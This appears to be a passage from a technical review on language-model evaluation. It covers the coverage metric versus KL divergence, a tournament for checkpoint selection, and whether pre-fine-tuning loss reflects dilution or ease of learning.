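The average doesn't show this because it combines all ten problems into one number. The logarithm of the ratio in the formula is the model's excess loss on a whole answer. Its mean is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the reducible part of the loss, while coverage measures how often the excess loss is above a threshold. A mean of 1 nat could come from an excess of 1 nat on every problem, or from 10 nats on one problem in ten and none on the rest.

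A low enough divergence does guarantee good coverage. Chen and colleagues show that

$$\text{Cov}_N \le \frac{D_{\text{KL}}}{\ln(N/e)}$$

where D_KL is the divergence for a whole answer. But D_KL usually grows with the length of the answer. A model that is only 0.01 nats per token above the minimum has a divergence of 10 nats on a 1,000-token solution. To guarantee that it misses no more than 10% of answers, the formula would need about 10⁴⁴ attempts.

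In practice, coverage can be much better than this guarantee. Suppose an outcome has a probability of 1 in 1,000, and a model learns from 500 examples that don't include it. If the model copies the frequencies in those examples, it gives that outcome a probability of zero. Its expected loss is then infinite, even though the outcome it fails to cover occurs only 0.1% of the time.

Chen and colleagues prove that ordinary training tends to produce good coverage if some model of the kind being trained can match the data exactly. If a model gave many training answers probabilities at least N times too low, each of those answers would add at least ln N nats to its loss, and training would lead to a different model. Their guarantee depends much less on answer length than the divergence does.

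The experiments used a reasoning task on graphs (networks of connected points). The divergence kept falling during training, but coverage sometimes got worse. Both measures predicted about equally well whether at least one of a few attempts would be right, but coverage was the better predictor when there were many attempts.

Nobody can compute coverage exactly on real text, because the true distribution is unknown. Chen and colleagues propose a tournament to choose between saved versions of a model. An evaluator compares each version with every rival and counts the held-out answers to which the rival gives at least N times as much probability. The evaluator then picks the version whose highest count against any rival is lowest. The comparison requires only each version's total token loss on each answer. In the graph task, the tournament selected better versions than choosing by lowest divergence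 did.

Good coverage is necessary and sufficient for success when a program checks N attempts and keeps the best one. Its link to reinforcement learning is less certain, because no one knows the minimum that such training requires. Coverage should matter less for supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns from right answers in the training data and doesn't have to find them itself.

### Dilution or ease of learning

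A base model's average loss could fail to predict its skill after fine-tuning because too few tokens depend on that skill to affect the average. In that case, the base models' loss on those tokens alone should correctly rank their skill after fine-tuning. The same models could also, or instead, differ in how easily they learn during fine-tuning, which no loss measured on a fixed text would show.

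Liu and colleagues' results clearly support ease of learning, but only for artificial text and classifiers trained on frozen models. The weight-decay study gives more limited support. In the OLMo 2 group with the longest training, the models that did better after fine-tuning had done worse beforehand on both benchmarks and loss. But in the three other groups with reported benchmark scores, the model that did best after fine-tuning had scored at least as well beforehand as the models it was compared with, so it may have started with more skill. Han and colleagues also didn't measure the loss on worked solutions before fine-tuning, and a low loss on their important steps might have identified the best models in advance.

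Zeng and colleagues measured perplexity only on general text, so their results are compatible with either explanation. Coverage is closer to dilution, because the model's probabilities already contain the information and averaging discards it. But here averaging hides a few badly predicted answers rather than a few tokens within each answer, and the remedy is to count failures instead of weighting tokens.

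None of these papers tests whether a token-weighted loss predicts skill after fine-tuning. Prasad and colleagues' test of LongPPL comes closest, but it compared training texts for a single base model, so it doesn't show whether a weighted loss could rank different base models. The gains from giving some tokens more weight in training don't show this either, because they only indicate which tokens are useful to learn from.

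The models from the weight-decay study would suit the missing test well. Researchers could take solutions from each reasoning task, find the tokens whose replacement changes the answer, and measure every base model's loss on them. They would then compare how well that loss, the average loss over all tokens in the same solutions, and the scores before fine-tuning predict the final results. If the loss on the critical tokens ranked the models correctly, dilution would be the better explanation. If models with equal losses on those tokens still differed in skill after fine-tuning, the cause would more likely be how easily they learn.

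A short fine-tuning trial would measure ease of learning more directly. An evaluator could train each model on a few hundred examples and see how far its loss falls on held-out solutions. This takes more compute than scoring a fixed text but much less than full fine-tuning. The evaluator would need to check the results against longer runs, because the model that improves fastest at first may not end up the best.
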